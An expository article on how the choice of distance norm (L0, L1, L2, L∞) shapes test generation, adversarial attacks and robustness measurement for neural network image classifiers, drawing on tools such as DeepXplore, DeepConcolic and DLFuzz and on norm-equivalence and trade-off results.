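# Does the choice of distance norm matter when testing neural networks, and why has none been shown to be best?

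## What a distance norm does in a neural network test

A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Much of the research on testing these programs concerns image classifiers, which take in the pixel values of a picture and return a label such as "car" or "face". The simplest test is to hold back some labelled pictures during training and count how many the trained network labels correctly. This test can miss many errors. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) shows a driving network that correctly steered left on one image of a road but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

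Testers make new inputs by slightly changing old ones, such as a known picture, then run the network again and check whether its answer changes. They measure the size of a change with a norm, a rule that turns any change to an input into a single number. Several norms are in common use, and they can rank the same two changes differently by size. Even if the choice of norm affects what the tests reveal, that does not show that any norm is better than the rest.

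### From a seed input to a test

A generated test starts from a seed input, whose correct label is already known. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, describes the usual loop. A tool draws seeds from a pool, mutates them, runs the network on the results, and uses a coverage measurement to decide which seeds to mutate next and how. It stops when it reaches a target coverage or uses up its computing budget. The inputs it has collected are the test suite.

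A coverage criterion is a rule for measuring how much of a network's internal behaviour a test suite has exercised. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where programmers measure the share of a program's code that their tests have run. Code coverage is useless for neural networks. In most of the systems that Pei and colleagues tried, one randomly picked input ran 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons, the network's small computing units. They proposed neuron coverage instead, which is the share of neurons whose output rises above a threshold on at least one input in the suite. Neuron coverage cannot show whether the network's answers to those inputs were wrong.

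A tester needs an oracle, which is whatever decides the correct answer for a test input. A person could be the oracle, but Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* that having people label every generated input costs too much, and that if a program could already give the right answers, there would be no reason to train the network. In some fields, people also struggle to judge the answer; for example, a security professional may be unable to tell whether a file is malicious without running it.

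The usual way out is inheritance. If the seed is a picture of a handwritten 7 and the tool has changed it only a little, the new picture is presumably still a 7, and a network that now answers 1 has failed. Write x for the seed and δ for the perturbation, the difference between the new input and the seed, so that the new input is x + δ. It takes over the seed's label as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where the double bars stand for the chosen norm and ε is a limit that the tester picks by hand, small enough to make the change nearly invisible. Nobody looks at the new picture. The inequality stands in for a human judgement, and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) is frank about this: ideally human perception would decide whether two inputs are close enough, and the norm bound is a pragmatic compromise.

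Some tools need no human labels. DeepXplore, built by Pei and colleagues, runs several networks on the same input and looks for disagreement, because if one steers left while the others steer right, one of them is probably wrong. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses another widely adopted oracle, which compares the network's answer on the mutated input with its own answer on the seed. This checks stability, not correctness, so a network that gets the seed wrong and the mutated input right would be recorded as having a fault. This oracle also depends on the two inputs being close, because a changed answer is evidence of a fault only if both inputs should get the same answer.

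An adversarial example is an input that the network gets wrong even though it is close to a correctly classified input and has the same correct label. The name is historical, and no adversary need be involved. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, define it by three conditions: a human gives both inputs the same label, the distance between them is within the limit, and the network gives them different labels. An automatic test checks the second and third conditions and assumes the first.

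### Four norms and two perturbations

A network's input is a list of n numbers, for instance the brightness of each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. If δᵢ is the change to the i-th number, the four usual norms are:

- L0: the number of entries where δᵢ is not zero
- L1: |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₙ|
- L2: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the ordinary Euclidean distance
- L∞: the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δₙ|

L1, L2 and L∞ belong to one family, (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p), with p equal to 1, p equal to 2, and the limit as p grows without bound. L0 is called a norm only by custom. A true norm doubles when every change doubles, but the number of changed entries stays the same. L0 does satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that two changes combined cannot be larger than the sum of their sizes, because two changes together cannot alter more entries than the first alters plus the second. Huang and colleagues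 mistakenly say that it breaks this rule. Each pixel in a colour image holds three numbers, so L0 could count either pixels or individual numbers. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, count a pixel once if any of its three values differs.

For example, perturbation A could change a single pixel of a greyscale picture by 0.9, while perturbation B changes 100 pixels of the same picture by 0.05 each.

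| Norm | A: one value by 0.9 | B: 100 values by 0.05 | Smaller change |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 100 | A |
| L1 | 0.9 | 5 | A |
| L2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | B |
| L∞ | 0.9 | 0.05 | B |

A is one dot that goes almost from black to white. B is a faint tint over a patch of 100 pixels, each changed by 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0 to 255 scale that image files use. L0 counts the changed pixels, whatever the size of each change, while L∞ measures only the largest change. L1 and L2 depend on both number and size, but L2 gives small changes less weight because it squares them, so B measures 5 in L1 and only 0.5 in L2. The order of A and B flips between L1 and L2, at a p of about 1.59.

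A seed, a norm and a radius ε define a norm ball, the set of all inputs within distance ε of the seed under that norm. For an input of two numbers, the L2 ball is a disc, the L1 ball is a diamond, and the L∞ ball is a square. The L0 ball of radius 1 is a cross made of two lines through the seed that extend to the limits of the permitted values.

A testing tool looks for failures only inside the ball, so the ball limits which failures it can find. Dunn and colleagues note that tests that stay inside an L∞ ball can expose only one sort of fault, a wrong answer when no pixel has changed by more than ε. With an L∞ radius of 0.1, perturbation B lies inside the ball and A lies outside, so the tool will miss A even if A breaks the network. With an L0 radius of 10, the tool could find A but would miss B.

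### Four jobs for one norm

A distance norm can have four uses in a testing tool, though papers often describe it as if it had only one. All four appear in DeepConcolic, which Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018) present in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*. Software engineers use "concolic" to mean alternating concrete runs with symbolic calculation. DeepConcolic runs the network on actual inputs, picks a coverage requirement that one of them nearly meets, and then solves for a new input that does meet it.

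**What the search minimises.** Many inputs might meet the requirement, and DeepConcolic looks for one close to the input it started from. Convenience affects the choice of norm here. One of DeepConcolic's solvers uses linear programming, which can handle L∞, because a limit on the largest change is a list of linear inequalities, but cannot handle L2. Attacks, the programs that search for adversarial examples directly, often minimise distance too. Carlini and Wagner describe an early one that seeks the smallest L2 change that makes the network return a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel within its permitted range.

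A distance norm can determine which inputs count as valid. DeepConcolic, for example, rejects a new input unless it lies within a set distance of an input whose classification is already known. A tool can limit the distance without minimising it. The fast gradient sign method, an attack, shifts every pixel by the same fixed amount, each in the direction that pushes the network towards a wrong label, and does not look for a smaller change that would work.

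Many testing tools expect the network to give a new input the same label as its seed. DeepConcolic instead expects it to match the label of the nearest classified input, which need not be the seed, and the norm determines which input is nearest. Suppose a new picture differs from a labelled 3 by perturbation A and from a labelled 8 by perturbation B. The 3 is closer under L1 and the 8 is closer under L2, so if the network answers 3, the test passes under L1 and fails under L2. This example is contrived, since pictures of different digits are normally much further apart, but it shows that the norm can affect the expected answer as well as the choice of test.

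Sun and colleagues report the smallest distance at which their tool found an adversarial example. It is 0.0039 in L∞, or one step on the 0 to 255 scale, and 1 pixel in L0. Each is the smallest possible change in its own unit, and neither can be converted into the other. A distance can also be reported in a different norm from the one used in the search, because any perturbation has a size in all four norms. However, Huang and colleagues observe that an attack may produce perturbations that one norm measures better than the others.

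### Robust accuracy and the robustness curve

A tester who wants a score for a network, and not a list of failures, can use robust accuracy: the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly whatever perturbation of size up to ε anyone applies. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, build it from δ*(x), the smallest perturbation that makes the network misclassify input x:

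robust accuracy at ε = share of inputs x for which ‖δ*(x)‖ > ε

An input that the network already gets wrong needs no perturbation, so it counts as a failure at every radius. No formula gives δ*(x) for a real network. Attacks search for it and return a perturbation that works but may not be the smallest. The measured distance is therefore at least as large as the true one, and the measured robust accuracy is at least as high as the true one, so a good score can come from a strong network or a weak attack.

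A robustness curve plots robust accuracy against the radius ε. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed examining robustness over this curve instead of at a single radius. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, show why a single point can mislead. They compared networks trained by different methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, using L∞ throughout. At a radius of 1/255, a network trained on adversarial examples had a robust accuracy of 62%, against 57% for one trained with a "robust loss", a training objective that penalises vulnerability to perturbations. At 4/255 the order had reversed, with 32% for the first network and 43% for the second, and at 8/255 the figures were 8% and 27%.

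A tester who has chosen a norm must also choose a radius, and that choice alone can determine which network looks better. Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results at only one radius. They found no stated reasons for the radii in common use. Comparing results across norms is even harder because each norm has its own curve, with its own unit on the horizontal axis.

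### No agreed best norm

Carlini and Wagner developed attacks for L0, L2 and L∞ but wrote, "we pass no judgement on exactly which distance metric is optimal". They thought none of the three matched human perception perfectly and left building a better measure to later research. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, saw no consensus on which norm to use and tested their defence against adversarial examples under all three. Sun and colleagues made a similar point about testing tools and let DeepConcolic's users pick the norm. Huang and colleagues, in a survey revised in 2020, listed the distance measure used by each testing method they covered and reported "no conclusion on which one is the best".

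These statements are less independent than they seem, because the survey and the DeepConcolic paper share five authors. They also report a lack of agreement, not a comparison that found the norms equally good.

No norm has been shown to be best partly because "best" means something different for each of the four jobs. For example, linear programming can handle L∞, which is a good reason to search with it but is irrelevant to whether a person would still see a 7 in the result.

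The question was still open when Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observed, in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, that researchers regularly default to a p of 1, 2 or ∞ without looking further. They varied p between 1 and 2 across nine networks and four image collections, and measured how smooth the resulting perturbations were and how sparse (how concentrated the change was in a few pixels). Values from 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best trade-off between sparsity and smoothness overall, though the best p depended on the network and the images. They did not measure whether tests at p = 1.4 would find more faults or inherit labels more reliably.

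## Which norms testing tools use, and why they chose them

The builders of testing tools have not settled on one norm, as they might have if one were plainly the most useful. A survey by Huang and colleagues compares testing methods in a table of 14 entries, of which four name a distance measure and ten say "n/a". The table lists L1 for DeepXplore, Jaccard distance for DeepTest, L0 and L∞ for DeepConcolic, and L∞ for a family of tools based on MC/DC. It does not list L2 for any tool. MC/DC, or modified condition/decision coverage, is a criterion from aviation software that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

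By Huang and colleagues' account, every tool should have an entry. They write that all the testing methods they cover relate to local robustness, which requires a network's answer to stay the same throughout a small region, and they define the oracle for it with a norm and a distance. The tools' own papers show that some of the blanks are mistakes, and that two of the four named distances do not limit the size of a perturbation.

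### What the tools measure and limit

DeepXplore measures variety by the average L1 distance between the generated images and their seeds, and treats a larger average as better. In three runs on 2,000 seeds from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, adding neuron coverage to the search objective raised the average from 237.9 to 283.3, from 194.6 to 253.2 and from 170.8 to 182.7. A tester who wanted the new images to stay close to their seeds would consider the larger averages worse.

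DeepXplore keeps its images realistic by restricting the types of change it can make. It may brighten or darken every pixel by the same amount, alter a single small rectangle, or add several tiny black rectangles that imitate dirt on a camera lens. No single norm suits all of these changes. Brightening all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L∞ size of only 0.1 but an L0 size of 784. Adding a black square of 4 by 4 pixels to a white area gives an L∞ size of 1 and an L0 size of 16.

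Pei and colleagues also tested networks that detect malicious Android apps from yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission. Changing a yes-or-no feature always changes it by 1, so the L∞ distance is 1 whether one feature changes or a thousand do. DeepXplore does not use a distance here either. It may add features to the app's manifest, the file that declares the app's components and permissions, but not remove them, because removing a permission could stop the app from working.

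DeepTest, a tool for driving networks, uses Jaccard distance to compare sets of neurons. Suppose that two transformations of the same photograph, such as a blur and a rotation, activate the neuron sets N₁ and N₂. Their Jaccard distance is

1 − (number of neurons in both sets) / (number of neurons in either set)

It is 0 if the sets are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. *DeepTest* (2017) uses it to show that different transformations tend to activate different neurons. The paper limits how much the images change by restricting each transformation to a range of settings, such as rotations of 3 to 30 degrees and shifts of 10 to 100 pixels. A photograph shifted by 10 pixels can be far from the original in all four norms, because most pixels now show a neighbouring part of the scene, but a person still sees the same road.

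Some of these changes also alter the correct answer. After a 30-degree rotation, for example, the right steering angle is unclear. DeepTest therefore reports faults only for transformations and settings at which the network's mean squared steering error stays close to its error on the original images. Unlike a norm limit, this filter depends on the behaviour of the network under test, so if a mild blur ruined the steering on most images, DeepTest would discard the blur as unsuitable and not report the faults.

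DLFuzz is one of the "n/a" entries, but it does use a norm, and it is the one missing from the table. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, describe a tool that mutates an image again and again, trying to activate more neurons and to change the network's answer. It keeps a mutated image for further mutation only if the image adds enough coverage and lies within an L2 distance of 0.02 from the original. (The survey also lists DLFuzz as a tool that needs several networks, although its main selling point is that it needs only one.)

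DLFuzz applies its limit of 0.02 only to the images it keeps for further mutation. An image that changes the network's answer goes into the results whatever its distance. For two of the MNIST networks, the average L2 distance of these results was 0.28 and 0.27, more than 13 times the limit. For three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the averages were between 0.0097 and 0.0167. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 failures by eye and found none in which the picture had turned into something else. Their inspection is better evidence than the limit that the original labels were still correct.

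At least three more of the "n/a" entries belong to methods that involve a norm:

- DeepGauge, which refines neuron coverage, has L∞ in a similar table that Sun and colleagues published in the DeepConcolic paper.
- Surprise coverage, which measures how much a test input differs from the training data, takes its test inputs from published attacks, and those attacks have norms of their own.
- A tool based on symbolic analysis creates failures by changing one or two pixels, which amounts to an L0 limit of 1 or 2.

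The "n/a" for DeepRoad makes sense because it uses a generative network to produce driving scenes in different weather, and a snowy road would not match a dry one pixel by pixel.

After these corrections, the table lists L0, L2 and L∞ as limits on test inputs, but no longer lists L1. A count of the entries as printed would misstate how common both L1 and L2 are.

### What a linear programme can handle

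The clearest technical reason for choosing a norm comes from the tools that solve linear programmes. A linear programme finds the smallest or largest value of a weighted sum, subject to limits on other weighted sums of the same variables. Solvers do this quickly, even with many variables.

Many neural networks are close to linear, though not linear as a whole. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Once a tester fixes which neurons have positive sums, every neuron's value is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

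DeepConcolic uses this to activate a neuron that no test has activated so far. It takes an existing image x, copies the on-or-off state of every neuron in the earlier layers, and flips the state of the target neuron. It then asks the solver for a new image x′ that fits this pattern. Many images may fit, so the programme also minimises the distance between x and x′. With L∞ it looks like this:

minimise t
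subject to −t ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ t for every pixel i, and the network's own linear constraints

The solver minimizes a variable t that must be at least as large as the change to any pixel, so t ends up equal to the largest change, which is the L∞ distance. For an MNIST image, this takes one extra variable and 1,568 inequalities, two for each pixel.

L1 also fits into a linear programme. Each pixel gets its own bound, and the solver minimises the total:

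minimise s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ
subject to −sᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ − xᵢ ≤ sᵢ for every pixel i, and the network's own linear constraints

This takes 784 extra variables and the same 1,568 inequalities. Sun and colleagues do not mention L1 when they explain which distances their method can use.

L2 does not work because the L2 ball has a curved surface, and a finite list of linear inequalities can only describe a shape with flat faces. This is more a limit of the solver than a fault in L2, since minimising the squared L2 distance under linear constraints is a quadratic programme, and efficient solvers exist for those too.

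L0 is harder to handle with linear programming. If a linear programme allows two images, it also allows the image halfway between them. An image that differs from the original only in the first pixel has an L0 distance of 1, as does one that differs only in the second. The image halfway between them differs in both pixels, so its distance is 2. Linear constraints alone therefore cannot describe the L0 ball. A tester could add a yes-or-no variable for whether each pixel has changed and count the changes, but such programmes can take far longer to solve. For L0, DeepConcolic instead uses a separate global optimisation method, which proved too slow for one of the three neuron-based coverage criteria that Sun and colleagues tried.

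Linear programming therefore leaves a choice between L1 and L∞, and the choice affects which test the tool generates. For example, if a neuron has three inputs with weights 3, 1 and 1, and its weighted sum must rise by 1, the smallest change in L1 raises only the first input, by 1/3, whereas the smallest change in L∞ raises all three by 1/5. Using linear programming does not make either test better at finding faults.

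*Testing Deep Neural Networks*, which introduced the MC/DC tools, minimises L∞ in every linear programme but says the best norm probably depends on the problem. Linear programming is practical only for small and medium-sized networks, so the paper adds a second method for networks with up to millions of neurons. This method repeatedly nudges an image in the direction that changes the network's output fastest. It doesn't need a linear distance, but it takes its starting image from the fast gradient sign method, which is built around L∞.

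### Norms that come with an attack

Testers can save the work of writing a new test generator by reusing published attacks, which already produce inputs that networks get wrong. Huang and colleagues consider existing attacks sufficient for generating tests under simple criteria such as neuron coverage. A tester who reuses an attack usually adopts its distance norm too.

| Attack | Norm | How the attack uses it |
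|---|---|---|
| L-BFGS | L2 | Looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label |
| Fast gradient sign method (FGSM) | L∞ | Moves every pixel up or down by the same amount, ε |
| Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) | L0 | Changes the most influential pixels first, up to a maximum number |
| DeepFool | L1, L2 and others in the same family | Treats the network as roughly linear and moves towards the nearest change of label, then repeats |
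| Carlini and Wagner's attack | L0, L2 or L∞ | Minimises the size of the change plus a penalty for failing to fool the network |

In some attacks the norm is a setting, and in others it is part of the method. FGSM computes

δ = ε × sign(gradient)

where the gradient shows how the network's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. The sign function throws away the size of each response and keeps only its direction, so every pixel moves by the full ε. The result has the largest L2 size that the L∞ limit allows. With an ε of 0.1 on a 784-pixel image, that is 0.1 × √784, or 2.8. FGSM cannot produce a change to one pixel alone unless the gradient is zero everywhere else.

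Unlike FGSM, JSMA makes large changes to a few pixels. It calculates how strongly each pixel affects the score of a chosen wrong label, changes the most influential pixel by a large fixed amount, and repeats until the network gives that label or the number of changed pixels reaches a limit. Huang and colleagues note that this calculation generally makes JSMA slower than FGSM. A tester who picks FGSM to save time has also chosen, perhaps unintentionally, faint changes to the whole picture over large changes to a few pixels.

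Tools can also combine attacks. The tests for surprise coverage came from FGSM, an iterative version of it, JSMA, and Carlini and Wagner's attack. They mixed changes measured in L∞ with changes measured in L0, which a single entry in the survey's table could not have described. Other attacks limit changes without these norms. One that Huang and colleagues describe rotates a picture by up to 30 degrees and shifts it by up to 3 pixels.

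### Reasons that concern the inputs

A few researchers chose a distance because of what it captures about the inputs. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) looked for regions in which a network should give every input the same label. Their method sorts labelled inputs into clusters of nearby points and keeps splitting the clusters until each contains only one label. It then assumes that every input within a certain radius of a cluster's centre should have the cluster's label. The verification program Reluplex tries to prove that the network gives all these inputs that label, and returns a counterexample if it finds one.

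The norm determines which points count as nearby. Gopinath and colleagues used Euclidean distance (L2) for a drone collision-avoidance network with five inputs. For MNIST, with 784 inputs, they switched to Manhattan distance (L1). They cited research which found that Euclidean distance becomes less useful for judging proximity as the number of dimensions grows, and that Manhattan distance remains more useful.

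This argument is based on the norm's merits for grouping data points, not for judging whether an altered image of a 7 is still a 7. Gopinath and colleagues also did not cluster the same data with both norms, so their results cannot show whether the switch helped.

Reluplex can handle L1 but not L2, so they checked every cluster with L1, including the drone clusters they had formed with L2. They justified this by writing that the L1 size of a change is never larger than its L2 size. In fact, it is never smaller; for example, a change of 3 in one input and 4 in another measures 7 in L1 and 5 in L2. Their conclusion still holds because an L1 ball lies inside the L2 ball of the same radius, so any counterexample Reluplex returns is inside the cluster.

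Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge that a proof of safety is weaker because it covers only the part of the cluster that Reluplex checked. That part is small, since in five dimensions an L1 ball fills about 5% of the volume of the L2 ball with the same radius. Of the 40 densest drone clusters, 18 passed as safe on this basis.

Distance alone also did not determine which counterexamples counted. Reluplex found counterexamples in six of the drone clusters, but the network's developers accepted a counterexample only if three of its five values (the intruder's heading and the speeds of both aircraft) matched those of nearby inputs that the network handled correctly. In two of the six clusters, no counterexample met this condition. No norm includes the developers' knowledge of which combinations of values mattered in flight.

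Zhang, Dai and Pelliccione (2019) objected that earlier methods neglected high-level information, such as what kind of object a picture shows. Their tool, *CAGFuzz*, therefore compares the "deep features" of the original and generated images instead of their pixels. These features are lists of numbers that a neural network computes to summarise a picture. *CAGFuzz* limits the change with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of the two lists and ignores their lengths. The aim is to keep the meaning of the picture the same, so that the original image's label still holds. The drawback is that the tester has to trust the network that computes the features, which may not reflect a change that a person would notice.

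The popularity of L∞ is weak evidence that it finds more faults or preserves labels better. Its users mostly adopted it because it suited their solver or came with an attack, so more tools built on the same solver would not strengthen the case for it. The tools do show that L∞ takes little computation in a linear programme and that L0 takes a lot. Showing which norm is better would require running the same search on the same network and seeds under different norms, then checking the failures and their labels. Of the tools above, DeepConcolic comes closest to this comparison, because Sun and colleagues ran it with both L∞ and L0.

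## What the mathematics says about changing the norm

A norm limit also determines which of the permitted perturbations does the most damage, and a little algebra shows which one that is for a linear classifier. Such a classifier computes a weighted sum of the input values, called the score, and chooses between two labels according to whether the score is above or below zero. Close to a given input, a neural network's scores behave in almost the same way:

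score(x + δ) ≈ score(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

Here g is the gradient, and its entry gᵢ is the rate at which the score changes with the i-th input value. An attack searches for the δ that changes the score the most, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

### The best perturbation under each norm

Under L∞, each value may move independently by up to ε. The best attack is therefore FGSM, which moves every value by the full ε and changes the score by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|).

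Under L1, the sizes of all the changes may add up to at most ε. Changing the i-th value by one unit changes the score by |gᵢ|, so the best attack changes only the value with the largest |gᵢ|. The score then changes by ε times that |gᵢ|.

The sum g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. L2 limits the length of δ to ε, so the sum is largest when δ has length ε and points the same way as g. The score then moves by ε√(g₁² + … + gₙ²).

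In all three cases the maximum is ε times a norm of the gradient. Mathematicians call this norm the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. L1 and L∞ are dual to each other, and L2 is its own dual. In general the dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Zhao (2026) derives the general rule from Hölder's inequality in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. By this inequality, g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ never exceeds ‖δ‖ₚ × ‖g‖_q.

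For a gradient of (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5), the results are:

| Norm | Best perturbation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (ε, ε, ε, ε) | 5ε |
| L2 | about (0.93ε, 0.31ε, 0.15ε, 0.15ε) | about 3.24ε |
| L1 | (ε, 0, 0, 0) | 3ε |

L0 is not in the table because it does not limit how much each value can change. With an L0 radius of k, the best attack on a linear score changes the k values that can move the score most, pushing each to the end of its permitted range.

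The L∞ attack moves the score furthest, by 5ε, because it has more perturbations to choose from. At the same ε, the L∞ ball contains the L2 ball, which contains the L1 ball. This does not make L∞ the harsher test, since an L1 attack with a radius 5/3 as large would move this score just as far. The ratio of radii that makes the two attacks equal depends on how evenly the network's sensitivity is spread over the input values, which can differ between networks. For a gradient of (3, 0, 0, 0), all three attacks move the score by 3ε, while for (1, 1, 1, 1) the L∞, L2 and L1 attacks move it by 4ε, 2ε and ε.

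Practical attacks on neural networks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Under L1, the best single step changes only one value. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found this far too slow, so instead of using the textbook step, they built an attack that changes all the values with the largest gradient entries at once, for example the top 1%.

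### Why equivalent norms are not interchangeable

A mathematician might object that the choice cannot matter much, because all norms on a space with finitely many dimensions are equivalent. This means that for any two of them, each is at most a constant times the other. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* lists the constants for the three true norms:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁ ≤ √n ‖δ‖₂ ≤ n ‖δ‖∞

None of these constants can be improved. The first three sizes are equal if only one value changes, and the last three are equal if all n values change by the same amount. The theorem does not cover L0, which is not a true norm.

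Theorists rely on the equivalence of norms. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents its results for L2 and extends them to other norms in an appendix. This is legitimate as long as the radius changes by the right factor, but that factor is what makes changing the norm difficult for a tester. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so n is 3,072 and √n is about 55.4.

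*Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the usual radii for CIFAR-10 as 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. If a network provably withstands every L∞ perturbation up to 8/255, or about 0.031, then by the inequalities it also withstands every L2 perturbation up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual L2 radius. A proof for L2 perturbations up to 0.5 carries over to L∞ only up to 0.5/55.4, or about 2.3/255.

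*Adversarial Robustness Curves* points out that robustness in L∞ at some radius implies robustness in the other norms at the same radius, so one test could in principle cover them all. But to cover L2 at 0.5 this way, a network would have to withstand L∞ perturbations of 0.5. At that radius an attack can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, so a picture of a cat and a picture of a lorry can become identical, and no network can then classify both correctly.

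The usual radii also allow very different changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the largest sizes that fit inside each ball are:

| Ball | Largest L∞ size | Largest L2 size | Largest L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, radius 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, radius 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, radius 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

Changing every value by 8/255, the most the L∞ ball allows, gives an L2 size of 8/255 × 55.4 = 1.74. An L1 radius of 12 allows an attack to switch 12 values completely between 0 and 1, or to move all 3,072 values by about 1/255.

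No ball in the table contains another. For L1 and L2, two perturbations are enough to show this. Switching one value completely gives a size of 1 in both norms, which is inside the L1 ball and outside the L2 ball. Moving every value by 2/255 gives an L2 size of 0.43 and an L1 size of 24, which is inside the L2 ball and outside the L1 ball. A survey, *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020), gives the general condition. For p smaller than q, neither ball contains the other when

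ε_q < εₚ < n^(1/p − 1/q) × ε_q

For L1 and L∞ on CIFAR-10, the limits are 0.031 and 96.4, and the usual L1 radius of 12 lies well between them.

How often a perturbation from one ball also lies in another depends on how the tester picks it. A perturbation drawn at random from the L∞ ball has an L2 size of about 1.0, twice the usual L2 radius, so almost none of the L∞ ball's volume lies inside the L2 ball. *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021) likewise puts the chance of landing in both an L∞ and an L2 ball close to zero for any realistic image size.

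L1 and L2 look much more alike by this measure. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) drew 1,000 random points from each of several balls in 3,072 dimensions and found that, for most radii, either the L1 ball mostly covered the L2 ball or the reverse. At the usual radii, a random point in the L1 ball has an L2 size of only about 0.31, so it nearly always lies inside the L2 ball. A tester who adds random noise would therefore gain little from running L1 as well as L2. Attack perturbations are not random, though. The best L1 perturbations make large changes to a few values, which puts them in the thin corners of the L1 ball that stick out of the L2 ball.

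Robustness in two norms can still give some protection in a third. Any perturbation outside both the L1 ball and the L∞ ball has an L2 size of at least about 0.22, so a network that is safe in both balls is safe in L2 up to 0.22. *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) proves that this guarantee rises to about 0.62 for a linear classifier. The inputs that a linear classifier gives one label all lie on one side of a flat boundary. If that side contains both balls, it also contains every point on a straight line between them, and with these points included there is room for a larger L2 ball. Croce and Hein conjectured that neural networks behave in roughly the same way. They trained networks against L1 and L∞ attacks only, using several pairs of radii that each give a linear classifier the same 0.62 guarantee, and the networks' L2 robustness curves were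 similar.

### A trade-off between L∞ and L1

Since the balls differ, a classifier might be safe in one and not in the other. Tramèr and Boneh proved that for some data this is unavoidable. In their model the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of yη, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

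For example, if d = 10,000 and α = 2, then η is 0.02. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 97.7% of the time.

The theorem concerns L∞ perturbations of size up to 2η and L1 perturbations of size up to 2. It states that for every classifier, of whatever kind,

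robust accuracy under L∞ + robust accuracy under L1 ≤ 100%

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 is right half the time under either attack, so it already reaches this limit. If p₀ is 0.95, two more sensible classifiers for the example score as follows:

| Classifier | L∞, radius 0.04 | L1, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95% | 0% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% |

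Shifting every feature by 0.04 cannot change the sign of x₀, but it can move the sum of the 10,000 weak features by 400, from 200 on the correct side to 200 on the wrong side. An L1 budget of 2 is just enough to turn x₀ from 1 into −1, but if applied to the weak features instead, it moves their sum by only 2.

The proof uses these two attacks. The L∞ attack shifts every weak feature by −2yη, so that the weak features look exactly as they would for the opposite label while x₀ stays as it was. The L1 attack flips x₀ and leaves the weak features alone. Now take an input whose strong feature looks like +1 and whose weak features look like −1. It could be a +1 input after the L∞ attack or a −1 input after the L1 attack, and nothing in it distinguishes the two cases. If the classifier answers +1, it is right in the L∞ case and wrong in the L1 case, and if it answers −1, the reverse holds. The same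 goes for the opposite mixture. Let a be the probability that the classifier answers +1 on the first mixture and b the probability that it answers +1 on the second. Then its accuracy is

- (1 + a − b)/2 against the L∞ attack
- (1 + b − a)/2 against the L1 attack

These always add up to 1. A stronger attack within the same limits can only lower them, which gives the theorem.

An earlier paper, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018), compares L2 and L∞ using two classes that lie on concentric spheres. The boundary that stays as far as possible from both classes in L2 is a third sphere halfway between them. The best boundary in L∞ has a different shape and comes close to the inner sphere at some points. If the radii are 1 and 3 and the space has 1,000 dimensions, the L2 boundary keeps an L2 distance of 1 from each class, whereas the L∞ boundary comes within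 an L2 distance of 0.09 of the inner one. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that no single boundary can in general be optimal in every norm. They also argued that a well-known network, trained to resist L∞ attacks but weak against L2 and L0 ones, had learned exactly what it was trained to do, and they objected to other researchers' description of it as having "overfitted" to L∞.

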